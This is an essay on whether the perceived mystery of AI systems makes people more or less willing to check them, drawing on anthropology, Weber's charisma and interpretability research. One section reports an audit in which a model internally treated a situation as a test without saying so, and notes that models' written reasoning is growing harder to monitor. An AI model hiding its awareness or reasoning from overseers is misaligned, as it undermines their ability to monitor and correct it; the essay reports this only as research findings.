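# How the perceived mystery of AI systems affects people's willingness to scrutinize them

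## Opacity, mystery and scrutiny defined

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as chatbots and credit-scoring programs usually give an answer without showing how they reached it. Most users could not follow the working if they saw it, and some suppose that nobody could. Psychologists, sociologists and anthropologists have studied how such beliefs affect people's willingness to question a machine. One prediction is that people who think a system is beyond understanding see no point in questioning it and accept its output. The competing prediction is that mystery makes people more cautious, because they hesitate to act on something nobody can explain.

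Research on how people use machines gives some support to both. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of interpretability among the reasons people distrust machines, which can lead them to ignore correct recommendations. It also describes how users can let errors through when a system cannot indicate its uncertainty or an organisation treats AI as an authority, because either can signal that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. The same gap in knowledge can apparently produce either response, so much must depend on how a person interprets it.

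### Not knowing, and kinds of not knowing

A system is opaque to a person when that person cannot find out how it reached its output. The same system can be more opaque to a customer than to an engineer who has the model's files. Perceived opacity is a person's belief that they cannot see how a system works, and this belief may be false. For example, a loan applicant might blame a refusal on an impenetrable algorithm when the bank used a simple points table that it would have shown them on request.

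Opacity becomes mystery when the person also believes that their ignorance cannot be remedied or is better left alone. Someone who regards a chatbot's workings as a question science has yet to answer faces opacity without mystery. This attitude is close to what the sociologist Max Weber called disenchantment, the belief that anything could in principle be explained and mastered by calculation.

*Varieties of Ignorance* (Davoodi and Lombrozo, 2022) provides good evidence that people draw this distinction. It reports three experiments on science and religion with 2,524 adults in the United States. In the first, 506 people named things they believed without knowing how or why they happen, for example that humans evolved from earlier primates or that God answers prayers. They then chose the most fitting reply to "how and why?" from "it's unknown", "it's unknown to me", "it's a mystery" and "it's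 a mystery to me". They most often chose "it's unknown to me" for scientific beliefs and "it's a mystery" for religious ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, agreement that the answer was "beyond human comprehension" was 3.8 points higher for religious beliefs than for scientific ones, and agreement that people should not try to answer was 2.1 points higher. These two statements match the two parts of mystery, that one cannot find out and that one ought not to.

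Among scientific beliefs, people who chose "mystery" thought investigation about as worthwhile as people who chose "unknown" did, and the same was true among religious beliefs. The data therefore do not show that the word "mystery" itself reduces curiosity. Within science, people who thought the answer was unknown to everyone, and not only to themselves, placed it further beyond human comprehension (by about 1.2 points) but also thought it slightly more worth investigating (by about 0.4).

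The other two experiments concerned experts who admit ignorance. In one, participants rated an imaginary expert who said "It's unknown" about a third of a point higher on curiosity, knowledge and devotion to truth than one who said "It's a mystery". In the last experiment, people rated their confidence in one of their own beliefs, imagined a trusted expert admitting not to know how or why it was so, and rated their confidence again. On a seven-point scale, confidence fell about half a point more for scientific beliefs than for religious ones. The expert's choice of word made no difference in this experiment.

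This suggests one way both predictions about AI could be right. If people hold a system to the standards of science, hearing that its makers cannot explain it should lower their confidence in it somewhat. If they treat it more like an article of faith, the same admission should have less effect. This is an extrapolation, because Davoodi and Lombrozo did not ask about machines, and they measured attitudes to inquiry and confidence in beliefs, not whether people check anything.

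### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) is a widely used account of why people cannot see how AI systems work. Burrell examines programs that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detectors and credit scores, and distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by a company or state, the observer's lack of technical training, and the characteristics of machine learning itself at the scale where it becomes useful.

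A customer who uses a commercial language model through an API, the channel by which outside software exchanges text with it, faces secrecy. Henry (2026) points out in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* that such a customer can send and receive text but observe nothing else. Someone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can read its internal state layer by layer. The company could end this secrecy by releasing the weights.

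Lack of training can make a system opaque to people even when nobody hides anything. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, published the code for a tool that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation, along with an interactive demonstration that anyone can open in a browser. The demonstration is still opaque to most people, because understanding the display requires some grasp of how the tool works. The tool sorts the model's internal activity into clusters, fits to each cluster a Jacobian (a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly), and combines the results with learned weights.

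A large language model's scale makes it opaque even to experts with full access. Developers train the model rather than write rules for how it should answer questions, and training produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights, with no explanation of what they do. Releasing the weights or teaching people to program does not reduce this kind of opacity. Only research can, and its results have been mixed.

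### What researchers can explain in December 2026

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the inside of trained networks, began with large hopes. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a 2025 essay that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and compared the goal to an extremely precise MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Two leading teams have since turned to shorter-term goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes Google DeepMind's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team could attack directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates more on work that should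 help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Existing tools are better than this retreat might suggest. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. It starts from two copies of the model. One copy describes a snapshot of the activity in writing, and the other rebuilds the snapshot from that description alone, so leaving out too much leads to a poor reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test but its written output gave no sign of this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so a fluent description may still mislead. Fraser-Taliente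 and colleagues therefore confirmed their findings with independent methods. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

A more capable model can be more opaque to someone who only reads its text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives overseers a relatively easy way to understand them, but this reasoning is becoming less useful for that purpose. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down the steps, and OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

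Researchers disagree about how much of AI systems remains unexplained. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata proposes the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, the small computing units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, partly support this hypothesis. They also find single neurons easier to interpret than earlier work assumed, and in their tests neurons generally identified harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment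 Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

Some of this disagreement probably arises because people count different things as understanding a model. Knowing what makes a neuron fire is far from knowing how the whole network arrived at a given answer, which is what a user who doubts that answer would want to know. Researchers can read many of the concepts active inside a model and can sometimes detect information that its text leaves out, but they cannot yet fully explain why a large model gave a particular answer.

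That position is easy to overstate. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany showed a slide with the words "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Henry, who was in the audience, agreed that no one fully understands AIs but objected to calling them black boxes. He argues that being unable to look inside a system is different from not yet fully understanding what one sees there, which is quite ordinary in a young science. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. On the evidence so far, the inside of a large model is an unknown in Davoodi and Lombrozo's sense, but a listener may well come away from such a slide thinking it is a mystery.

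### Scrutiny as something people do

People can check an AI system's answer without knowing how the system produced it. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a 2023 case in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers could have found the error by looking up the cases, which requires no knowledge of neural networks, so the model's opacity did not in itself prevent them from checking.

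Scrutiny means what people do to test a system, such as checking its outputs, asking for reasons, comparing its answers with other sources, contesting a decision, refusing a result or reporting a fault. It does not include their feelings about the system. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise treat overreliance as an action, accepting a wrong output, and distinguish it from trust. People's actions may not match their trust in a system. A pharmacist may trust a dosage program but check it anyway because the rules require it, while a clerk with a low opinion of a program may accept its answer to save time.

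Most experiments on people and AI do not record scrutiny. Many count how often participants accept a system's answers, which can be a very misleading measure of scrutiny. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and four people use it in different ways.

| How the person decides | Answers accepted | Errors let through | Correct answers thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 10 | 0 |
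| Accepts 90 at random | 90 | about 9 | about 9 |
| Checks all 100 and rejects the wrong ones | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Distrusts the system and accepts 50 at random | 50 | about 5 | about 45 |

The person who accepts 90 answers at random and the person who checks everything both accept 90%, but the first lets through about nine errors and the second none. The distrustful person looks the most critical of the four because they accept the fewest answers, but they have tested nothing, and they reject some 45 good answers along with about five errors. If mystery lowers acceptance in an experiment, participants may therefore have become more suspicious without scrutinizing anything.

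Weight on advice, another common measure, also doesn't show whether a person checked the advice. It records how far they move from a first estimate toward the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Someone who guesses that a house is worth $200,000, hears $300,000 from a program and settles on $250,000 scores 0.5, whether they looked up recent sales nearby or split the difference. Receptivity, the willingness to use AI or have it do a task, is an even less direct measure of checking, since a person may be keen to use a system and still check its output carefully.

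Counting the errors that people let through is a better measure of scrutiny, but an imperfect one, because an expert may spot a wrong answer at a glance and a novice may check it carefully and still miss the mistake. Recording whether people opened the source or asked a follow-up question, for example, gives the most direct evidence.

Checking matters more because many systems answer even when they lack the correct answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the independent AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, gives results from the firm's test of factual knowledge. One of the test's measures, the "hallucination rate", is how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting.

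These are shares of the questions a model could not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model knew the answers to 80 questions out of 100 and guessed at 59% of the other 20, it would give about 12 wrong answers and decline to answer about 8 times. Its user would receive 92 answers, roughly one in eight of them false. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can state fabrications in the same fluent and often confident language as facts. A model that guesses often can also know a lot. Only one model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test. A user who has seen such a system be right many times will find little in the look of its next answer to show that it needs checking.

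## How technical difficulty comes to look like magic

People were deferring to things they could not explain long before AI existed. The British anthropologist Alfred Gell gives a detailed account of how this happens in "The Technology of Enchantment and the Enchantment of Technology", an essay in *The Art of Anthropology* (1999). Gell wanted to know why carvings, paintings and models have such a hold on the people who look at them. He argues that the hold comes mainly from viewers' ideas about how someone made the object, and much less from how it looks.

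Gell deliberately ignores whether the art is good. He compares this to how sociologists of religion study the way a belief affects a society without assuming the belief is true. The same approach suits AI, because researchers can study how awe at a system affects people without first deciding whether the system deserves it.

### Knowing the materials but not the method

In the Trobriand Islands, east of mainland Papua New Guinea, men sail between islands to exchange shell necklaces and arm-shells in a ceremonial system called the Kula. Their canoes carry carved prow boards meant to dazzle the exchange partners watching from the shore, so that they give away better shells than they had intended.

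Gell first considers whether the pattern alone could do this. The boards have bold circles that resemble eyes, and their curves pull the viewer's gaze in opposite directions. He accepts that people may be innately sensitive to such things but thinks the effect is too mild to make anyone lose his judgment. He thinks the board works because the partner takes its dazzling look as a sign of magic. The partner believes that only a carver with superior magic could have made it, and that the canoe's owner must have such a carver working for him. Gell says a plastic cast would lack this power even if it looked identical.

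Gell's other main example is a model of Salisbury Cathedral, about two feet high and built entirely from matchsticks and glue, which he saw in a side chapel there when he was about eleven. As an adult he remembered the model but nothing of the cathedral itself. He had often handled matches and glue, so he understood the problems the modeller faced, but he could not imagine the skill and patience needed to solve them. He felt "the deepest awe" and put a penny in the collecting box, although he cared nothing about the upkeep of cathedrals.

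He knew the materials, and a boy who had never used glue would have had little sense of how hard the job was. Gell finds the same pattern in the popularity of *Old Time Letter Rack* (1894), John F. Peto's extremely realistic painting of letters, ribbons and drawing pins. Everybody knows what paint is, but few people can work out how anyone makes it look like ribbon. Gell remarks that nobody would give tuppence for the picture if it were a photograph.

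A viewer who cannot work out how an object was made from its materials credits the maker with powers greater than his own. Gell adapts an idea from the sociologist Georg Simmel, who held that people value things in proportion to how difficult they are to get. For Gell, what matters is how difficult the technique is to understand. When a technique is beyond him, he is "forced to construe [it] as magical". He concedes that a matchstick cathedral may be easier or harder to build than the viewer imagines. Enchantment therefore depends on how opaque the method seems to the viewer, and a mistaken belief about the method can produce it just as well as a true one.

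The viewer's admiration also creates an unequal relation between people. Gell's example is Bernini's marble bust of Louis XIV. A subject of the king could not quite tell what Bernini had done to the marble, nor could he grasp how the king's power over him worked. The bust gave that power a visible form and so increased the king's authority. The person who commissions a work often gets most of the benefit. The sculptors and glaziers of the medieval church are anonymous, and the moral authority of their work went to the church.

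Gell's theory extends fairly easily to chatbots, and Maria Luce Lupetti and Dave Murray-Rust apply it to AI products in *(Un)making AI Magic* (2024). A chatbot's words correspond to the matchsticks in Gell's example. Most users have written letters and essays and know roughly how long it takes, but they cannot retrace how a program produces one in seconds. Gell's theory predicts that awe will be greatest among people who have tried the task themselves, and that the resulting authority will go more to the company that owns the system, or to the hospital or court that uses it, than to the engineers.

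Gell gives little evidence that enchantment changes what people do. He rejects the idea that the boards work by disturbing perception, since it has no empirical support, but he offers no record of partners giving away more shells because of a board. He says only that people credit the magic when a partner is unexpectedly generous. Putting the penny in the box was a real action, but it was a tribute to the modeller and doesn't show whether enchantment affects checking.

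People who cannot make something may still be able to judge it. The young Gell could have walked outside and compared the model with the cathedral, much as the lawyers with the invented citations could have looked up the cases. Gell's argument predicts less scrutiny only if people who could not have produced a piece of work feel unqualified to question it. Some people surely do feel this way, but Gell does not argue for this, and his essay is about art.

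### Weber's streetcar

Most people use machines they do not understand without finding them magical. *Science as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919) gives the example of a streetcar passenger who, unless he is a physicist, has no idea how the car got into motion. He does not need to know, because he can count on its behaviour and plan accordingly. Weber thought that people in societies without machines knew far more about their own tools. He bet that the economists in his audience would nearly all give different answers if asked how money can buy things.

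Modern life, then, does not make people better informed about the things around them. For Weber, the passenger is set apart by his belief that he could find out how the streetcar works whenever he wished, because no mysterious forces are involved. Weber calls this belief disenchantment, or *Entzauberung* in German, which means something like "de-magification".

A user's ignorance of how a chatbot works therefore doesn't threaten disenchantment, since Weber's streetcar passenger didn't know how the streetcar worked either. Experts' ignorance is more of a problem. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) points out that Weber's view, as the political theorist Jane Bennett reads it, requires experts to be able in principle to explain everything, even if the average person cannot. Campolo and Crawford think deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, fits badly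 with this view because its specialists cannot fully explain its results.

The words "in principle" are important here. The passenger could have asked an engineer for a full answer and got it that afternoon. No one today can give a chatbot's user a full answer, but someone who knows of the progress in interpretability can still believe that the remaining questions have answers. For AI to reverse disenchantment, people would have to believe that research could never explain it, or that something other than calculation was at work. Experts' partial ignorance might encourage either belief, but it does not justify them.

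AI could also undermine disenchantment by being hard to predict. Weber's passenger is calm because the streetcar behaves regularly. A chatbot that answers well for weeks and then invents a court case is much harder to count on. Weber says that people who believe in mysterious powers use magical means to master them or plead with them. Some writers see something similar in how people word their requests to chatbots. In *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, de Waal Malefyt and Artz (2026) argue that language models call for ritual precision with words instead of technical commands, and they regard this magic as a positive force. But a user can try several wordings and compare the results, which is more like experimenting than using magic.

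Weber's streetcar passenger also boards without inspecting the motor or asking to see the engineer's drawings. So a disenchanted person may examine a machine as little as an enchanted one does, and the difference may only appear when something goes wrong. If the streetcar breaks down, the disenchanted passenger expects that somebody can find the fault and that somebody is responsible for it.

### Accuracy without explanation

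Campolo and Crawford are mainly concerned with this expectation of responsibility. They use "enchanted determinism" to mean a way of talking that presents deep learning as magical and beyond present science, but also as able to detect the truth about people's identities, emotions and characters. The enchantment comes from the missing explanation, and the determinism comes in when institutions use the predictions to sort people, for example to decide who gets credit or bail, and give them little chance to object.

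They distinguish enchanted determinism from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures. Enchanted determinism takes hold when a system succeeds, at least by the measure its makers chose, because nobody would be impressed by a program that made useless predictions for unknown reasons.

Campolo and Crawford's example from games is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game astonished expert onlookers. A *Wired* reporter called it beautiful and a move no human would make, and Lee said he was speechless. Lee is a good example of Gell's enchanted viewer, since few people alive knew the board and stones better. Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimisation after training on a huge number of past games. They wrongly add that it analysed every possible move, which no computer could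 do in Go. AlphaGo used its networks to pick out promising moves and looked ahead from those. But they are right that one can describe the method without mentioning genius.

Researchers made an adversarial example, an input designed to cause errors, by slightly altering a photograph of a panda that an image-recognition program had labelled correctly. They chose the changes that would most increase the program's error. The new picture looked the same to a person, but the program labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. Campolo and Crawford conclude that a system can predict accurately without grasping its task in any way people would recognise, and that this creates risks nobody can easily see. They warn that someone could alter stop signs to fool self-driving cars.

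This case fits their thesis less well than AlphaGo does. They say that enchantment depends on success, and here the program failed. The researchers who discovered the weakness were also hardly enchanted. Because they did not fully understand the networks, they scrutinized them more, attacking them to see what would happen and then publishing the results.

The most troubling case is a 2018 study in which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University tried to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They collected the photographs from a dating website where people had stated their orientation. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simpler statistical model used those scores to classify the person. According to Campolo and Crawford, the system was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, while human judges recruited online were right 61% and 54%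 of the time.

Wang and Kosinski could not say exactly why their system did better than people. They suggested that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and that the results were consistent with a theory about hormones before birth. Campolo and Crawford object that consistency with a theory is weak support for it, and that the paper offered accuracy figures in place of an explanation. The sample included only white faces, two genders and two orientations. Doing better than one group of online workers is weak evidence about human ability in general, and it has no bearing on whether anyone should judge sexuality from faces.

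None of these objections requires looking inside the network. Campolo and Crawford examined where the photographs came from, whom the study left out, and what it compared the machine with.

Campolo and Crawford argue from such cases that enchantment protects makers from accountability. If nobody can explain a system's decisions, its makers can answer complaints by asking "how could we have known?" If the system also scores better than people, its accuracy seems to justify using it, and people stop asking whether anyone should make such predictions. The people it classifies don't know what to contest or whom to blame. Campolo and Crawford don't expect better explanations alone to solve this, because an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to someone refused bail.

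In Gell's examples, mystery brings credit to the maker or patron. Campolo and Crawford argue that it also spares the maker blame, which assumes that the public will credit a company for its machine's successes without holding it responsible for the failures. Gell notes that people sometimes attribute a work of art to divine inspiration or an ancestral spirit instead of the person who made it. A company could avoid blame in a similar way, by presenting a bad decision as something its model did on its own.

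But ignorance does not always work as an excuse. A company that releases a product it does not understand may look more negligent for that reason. Regulators approve some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, but they require trials of what the drugs do to patients. An unexplained mechanism can be a reason to ask for more evidence about results. Campolo and Crawford show that experts and journalists often describe deep learning as mysterious, but not that a company escaped liability because of such talk or that people who heard it contested fewer decisions. They worded the excuse "How could we have known?" themselves and do not attribute it to any company.

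### Whether people mean it

The sociologist William Stahl studied magical language in press coverage of computers. Of 175 articles about computer technology in *Time* magazine, 36% used explicitly magical vocabulary, according to figures from his 1999 book cited in Stef Aupers's *The Force Is Great* (2009). Stahl concluded that magical discourse was "alive and well" in industrial North America.

The count shows that such language was common, but not that anyone believed it. Journalists also write about magical evenings and wizards of finance. To show that computers were a special case, we would need to know how often *Time* used the same words about other subjects, such as medicine or baseball. Even if it used them more often about computers, readers could have enjoyed the language and still judged a computer by whether it worked.

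People sometimes compare AI to magic or alchemy to criticise it. In the 1960s the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy because he thought early successes were hiding deep problems. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, later called machine learning alchemy to complain that nobody knew why certain models worked. Campolo and Crawford treat remarks like these as part of the same discourse as the admiring ones, but Rahimi was asking for more scrutiny. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom they also quote, was describing an unsolved problem when he called the success of deep learning "still a kind of magic", and he said that researchers were beginning to understand it.

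Ordinary users can be just as level-headed when they compare AI to magic. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from members of the public. One person likened AI to magic because you just ask for something and "it does it quickly and usually accurately". The word "usually" suggests that this person also expects mistakes. The comparison is close to another of Gell's ideas, that magic is the ideal of getting a result without work, and that people measure the labour real techniques require against this ideal.

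Some people mean it more literally. In 2001, Aupers interviewed about 20 "technopagans" in Silicon Valley, most of them programmers and engineers who combined modern paganism with their work on computers. Several said that working with digital technology had led them to see it as truly mysterious. One, Lorry Wood, could explain most of what went on inside a PC but not down to the level "where all the zeroes meet the ones". Aupers picked this group because it was unusual, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how common such beliefs are, but they do show that people with technical expertise can hold them.

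A figure of speech might still affect scrutiny by changing which questions occur to people. Karla Saari Kitalong's article *You Will* (2000) describes magical language in advertising, journalism and technical writing, and proposes teaching students to notice when they use it unwittingly. *Imposing AI* (2025) argues that magical metaphors in AI products help to avoid questions about efficiency and environmental effects, since examining how the products work would spoil the illusion. This is plausible, but counting metaphors cannot confirm it. Davoodi and Lombrozo found no sign that the word "mystery" by itself made people less interested in investigating, which is a reason not to infer too much from vocabulary. Researchers would learn more by asking people who call AI magical whether anyone could explain it, and then recording whether they check its answers.

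### Whether the magic wears off

If enchantment comes from being unable to imagine how something was done, it might fade as a technology becomes familiar. Gell says that people in societies used to cameras find photography uncanny but think of it as a natural process, like a caterpillar turning into a butterfly. The photographer only presses a button and so earns little prestige. Where cameras are unfamiliar, people have often credited photographers with occult powers.

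Someone who types a request and receives a picture is in much the same position as Gell's photographer. On Gell's theory, such users should get little credit once everyone knows how easy the process is. An AI-made picture should also impress people less than an identical painting, just as a photograph of Peto's letter rack would impress them less than his painting of it.

People may respond differently to the system itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (2023) suggests that much of the awe at generative AI comes from abilities that emerge in training and that nobody explicitly built. If people see this as natural growth, Gell's comparison with the caterpillar implies that they will find it uncanny without feeling inferior to anybody. If they credit brilliant engineers instead, those engineers or their employer should gain the kind of authority that Bernini's marble gave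 the king. Gell does not discuss the prestige of camera manufacturers, which would be the closest parallel to that of AI companies.

Gell does allow for awe to return. A photographer can gain prestige by taking pictures that seem impossible with a familiar camera. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that drafts polite emails should soon seem ordinary, while one that does something its users thought it couldn't do should amaze them again. Since AI systems keep gaining abilities, Gell's theory predicts repeated bursts of awe at new feats and growing indifference to old ones, rather than lasting enchantment.

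The history of earlier media is roughly consistent with this. *Conjuring a Magical Medium* (Chess, 2026) notes that new technologies often carry "a patina of magic", and that telegraphy, photography, radio, film and television all arrived alongside occult beliefs and practices. In a student talk, *rMA Thesis Conference 2015*, Rowson (2015) describes an April 1984 *Time* cover that shows a floppy disk levitating above Bill Gates's finger and calls software the magic inside the machine. Rowson argues that the press used such language to stress that computers were new and mostly dropped it once they became ordinary, apart from moments such as Apple's launch of the "magical" iPad in 2010. This interpretation is based on a few examples, and Rowson did not count how the language changed over time.

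Even if the awe fades, people may not start checking. Rowson observes that by 2015 computers had become so familiar that people hardly noticed them, although the source of their abilities was still hidden. Much like them, Weber's streetcar passenger feels no awe and inspects nothing. His habit does little harm as long as the streetcar behaves the same way every day, but it is riskier with a chatbot whose answers are sometimes guesses.

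## Charismatic authority and how it survives failure

The carvers and sculptors Gell describes won prestige by doing things their viewers could not. Gell says little about what happens to that prestige when the work goes wrong. Max Weber deals with this in his theory of charisma, a word he used more narrowly than most people do now.

### Recognition and proof

Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization, Part III. Economy and Society*, distinguishes three reasons why people accept an authority as legitimate. They may obey an official because the law gives the office its powers, or a chief because tradition puts him in charge. They obey a charismatic leader because they believe the leader personally has powers ordinary people lack. Weber's examples include prophets, war heroes and Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler.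 Weber counts leaders as charismatic if their followers believe in their powers, whether or not the powers are real. *Charisma disenchanted* (2013) likewise argues that charisma comes more from followers' recognition than from the leader's magnetism.

Followers recognise a charismatic leader because of some sign or proof, which Weber says was originally always a miracle. They give this recognition freely but also regard it as a duty, and the leader treats anyone who withholds it as failing in that duty. This sense of duty is the most direct way charisma affects scrutiny, because followers may think it wrong to ask for evidence.

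Weber thought a charismatic leader would probably lose his authority if he went a long time without success, and above all if he failed to benefit his followers. In China, a drought or flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, because it suggested that he lacked the virtue his position required. So charisma can survive a few failures but probably not a long run of them, though Weber doesn't say how long the run must be.

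Charisma can also last by changing form. When a leader dies, his followers usually want the movement and their own positions in it to continue, so they pass his authority to an heir or to whoever holds a certain office. Weber calls this routinization. A Catholic priest, for example, gets his powers from ordination, so his sacraments are valid even if he is a scoundrel. His personal failings are no longer evidence against his authority. People who trust a new AI model because of its maker's name may be doing something similar, although they may also be making a sensible guess from the maker's earlier products.

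### Listening to a healer in a brain scanner

If followers feel a duty to believe, they might listen less critically. *A review of the neuroscience of religion* describes a 2011 Danish brain-imaging study that tested how assumptions about a speaker's abilities affect the listener's brain. Schjoedt and colleagues played prayers to Christian and secular participants and told them that some of the speakers had healing powers. When the Christians heard the supposed healers, activity fell in frontal networks that help people plan and control their thinking. *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, a systematic review, interprets this as a "suspension of critical evaluation" and compares it to susceptibility to hypnosis.

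The result fits Weber's theory, but it is weak evidence that the listeners were less critical. The same networks support working memory and attention, so activity might also fall because people relax or become absorbed in a prayer. A prayer also contains few claims that a listener could recognize as false.

Other imaging research gives further reason for caution. *Neural correlates of religious behavior related to Christianity*, a meta-analysis, linked Christian belief to frontal regions associated with working memory and executive function, but its separate analyses of Christian participants found no significant results at the pre-set threshold. A more direct test would be to put factual errors into a talk, tell half the audience that the speaker was exceptionally gifted, and count how many errors each half noticed.

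### A laptop that kept its admirers

Weber mostly had people in mind, but other scholars have extended his idea. Barisione, in *Reviving Meta-personal charisma in Max Weber*, argues that much of *Economy and Society* treats charisma as more than a personal quality. Ames, in *Charismatic Technology* (2015), applies the idea to the XO, a laptop that the One Laptop per Child project unveiled in 2005 and whose leaders hoped would transform education in poorer countries. Ames argues that an object's charisma comes from the promise of what it will do, and can persist even when the object does not fulfill that promise.

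The XO laptop fell short of its promises in many ways. Its most celebrated feature was a hand crank for charging the battery, but no working prototype ever had one. The project called it the "hundred-dollar laptop", yet the price never fell below $188. The project's leaders wanted hundreds of millions in use but sold about 2.5 million. A special key for viewing a program's source code often did not work, and in months of observation Ames never saw anyone press it. The laptops could connect directly to one another, but they slowed to a halt if more than a few did.

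Many admirers were undeterred. Google, Red Hat and other companies gave the project millions of dollars between 2005 and 2008, and volunteer programmers kept improving its software. Journalists were still mentioning the hand crank about a decade after the launch. They also repeated unsubstantiated stories about children who used the laptop to teach their parents to read. Ames thinks charisma makes a technology's progress seem natural and inevitable, so criticism and debate start to seem unnatural.

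Weber expected charisma to fade after repeated failure, but the XO's charisma may have survived because its admirers were mostly not its users. In Henry Jenkins' *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (2019), Ames says that almost none of the children cared about the project's vision, and that those who used the laptop at all pursued their own interests with it. A broken screen deprived a child of a computer but did not affect donors or journalists abroad. Weber thought leaders lose authority mainly by failing to benefit their followers, and these followers had never expected to benefit from using the laptop themselves.

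The laptop confirmed their own beliefs. Ames says the project's developers imagined a precocious, rebellious child with a taste for science, much as they remembered themselves. The laptop's failure in a classroom did little to change that picture. If AI works the same way, admiration for a system should last longest among people who read about it or buy it for others, since they do not have to live with its mistakes.

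Ames treats the laptop's continued appeal despite its failures as the sign of charisma, so she cannot also use charisma to explain that appeal. A journalist who mentioned the hand crank without checking may have been devoted to the project or may just have copied an old article. Charisma would explain the failure to check only in the first case.

### Testing the poison and trusting the oracle

The Azande of central Africa offer a more detailed example of how an authority can survive its mistakes, in this case among believers who used it themselves. The British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied them in the late 1920s, mainly in what was then Anglo-Egyptian Sudan. *Bruxaria, Oráculos e Magia entre os Azande* (Evans-Pritchard, 2005), the Portuguese edition of his 1937 book, describes how they consulted an oracle by giving poison to young fowls. The operator forced the poison, called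 *benge*, into a bird's beak, and someone asked a question, such as whether witchcraft threatened a man's health. The bird's death or survival gave the answer. An important question required two birds, and the verdict counted only if one died and the other lived.

Evans-Pritchard found that the two tests contradicted each other about half the time, as one would expect if the poison worked by chance. Suppose that each bird dies with probability *p*, whatever the question. The tests contradict each other when both birds die or both live, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals one half when *p* is one half and is larger for any other *p*. The Azande therefore repeatedly ran an experiment whose results suggested that the oracle's answers were unrelated to the truth.

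They noticed the contradictions and were not surprised by them. Evans-Pritchard lists eight explanations they gave for the oracle's failures:

- someone had gathered the wrong kind of plant
- someone had broken a taboo
- a witch had interfered
- the owners of the forest where the plant grew were angry
- the poison was too old
- ghosts were angry
- someone had used sorcery
- the poison had lost its strength through use

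Each of these explanations attributed the failure to a particular batch of poison or occasion. Some also made a failure count as support for the wider belief system. If witchcraft could spoil a verdict, a wrong verdict was a further sign that witches were active, and people consulted the oracle largely to protect themselves from witches.

The Azande were careful with the poison and willing to doubt it. They tested each new batch to make sure it killed some birds and spared others, and if four medium-sized birds in a row survived, they threw it away. When they suspected a batch, they sometimes tested it with an absurd question, such as telling the poison to kill the bird if the speaker was going to pierce the moon with his spears that day. If the bird died, he knew the poison was bad. People with an interest in the result watched the operator work and often directed him.

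This was scrutiny, but only of the particular poison and the procedure. Evans-Pritchard says that the Azande never doubted the oracle in general. They had no theory of how it worked and knew only that it did. Polanyi's *The Stability of Beliefs* (1952) reports that Evans-Pritchard often asked what would happen if somebody gave a bird the poison without first speaking to it. The Azande did not know and were not interested, and thought that only a European would waste good poison on such a thing. The experiment could have shown whether the words made any difference, so in this case a lack of curiosity about how something worked prevented a useful test.

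Polanyi gives three reasons why such beliefs are so stable. First, people answer objections one at a time, and each answer relies on other beliefs they are not then questioning. Second, they have a stock of extra explanations for awkward cases. Third, a rival idea, such as that *benge* is a natural poison, needs many examples to support it, but people dismiss each one as it comes because they do not yet have the idea that would make it significant.

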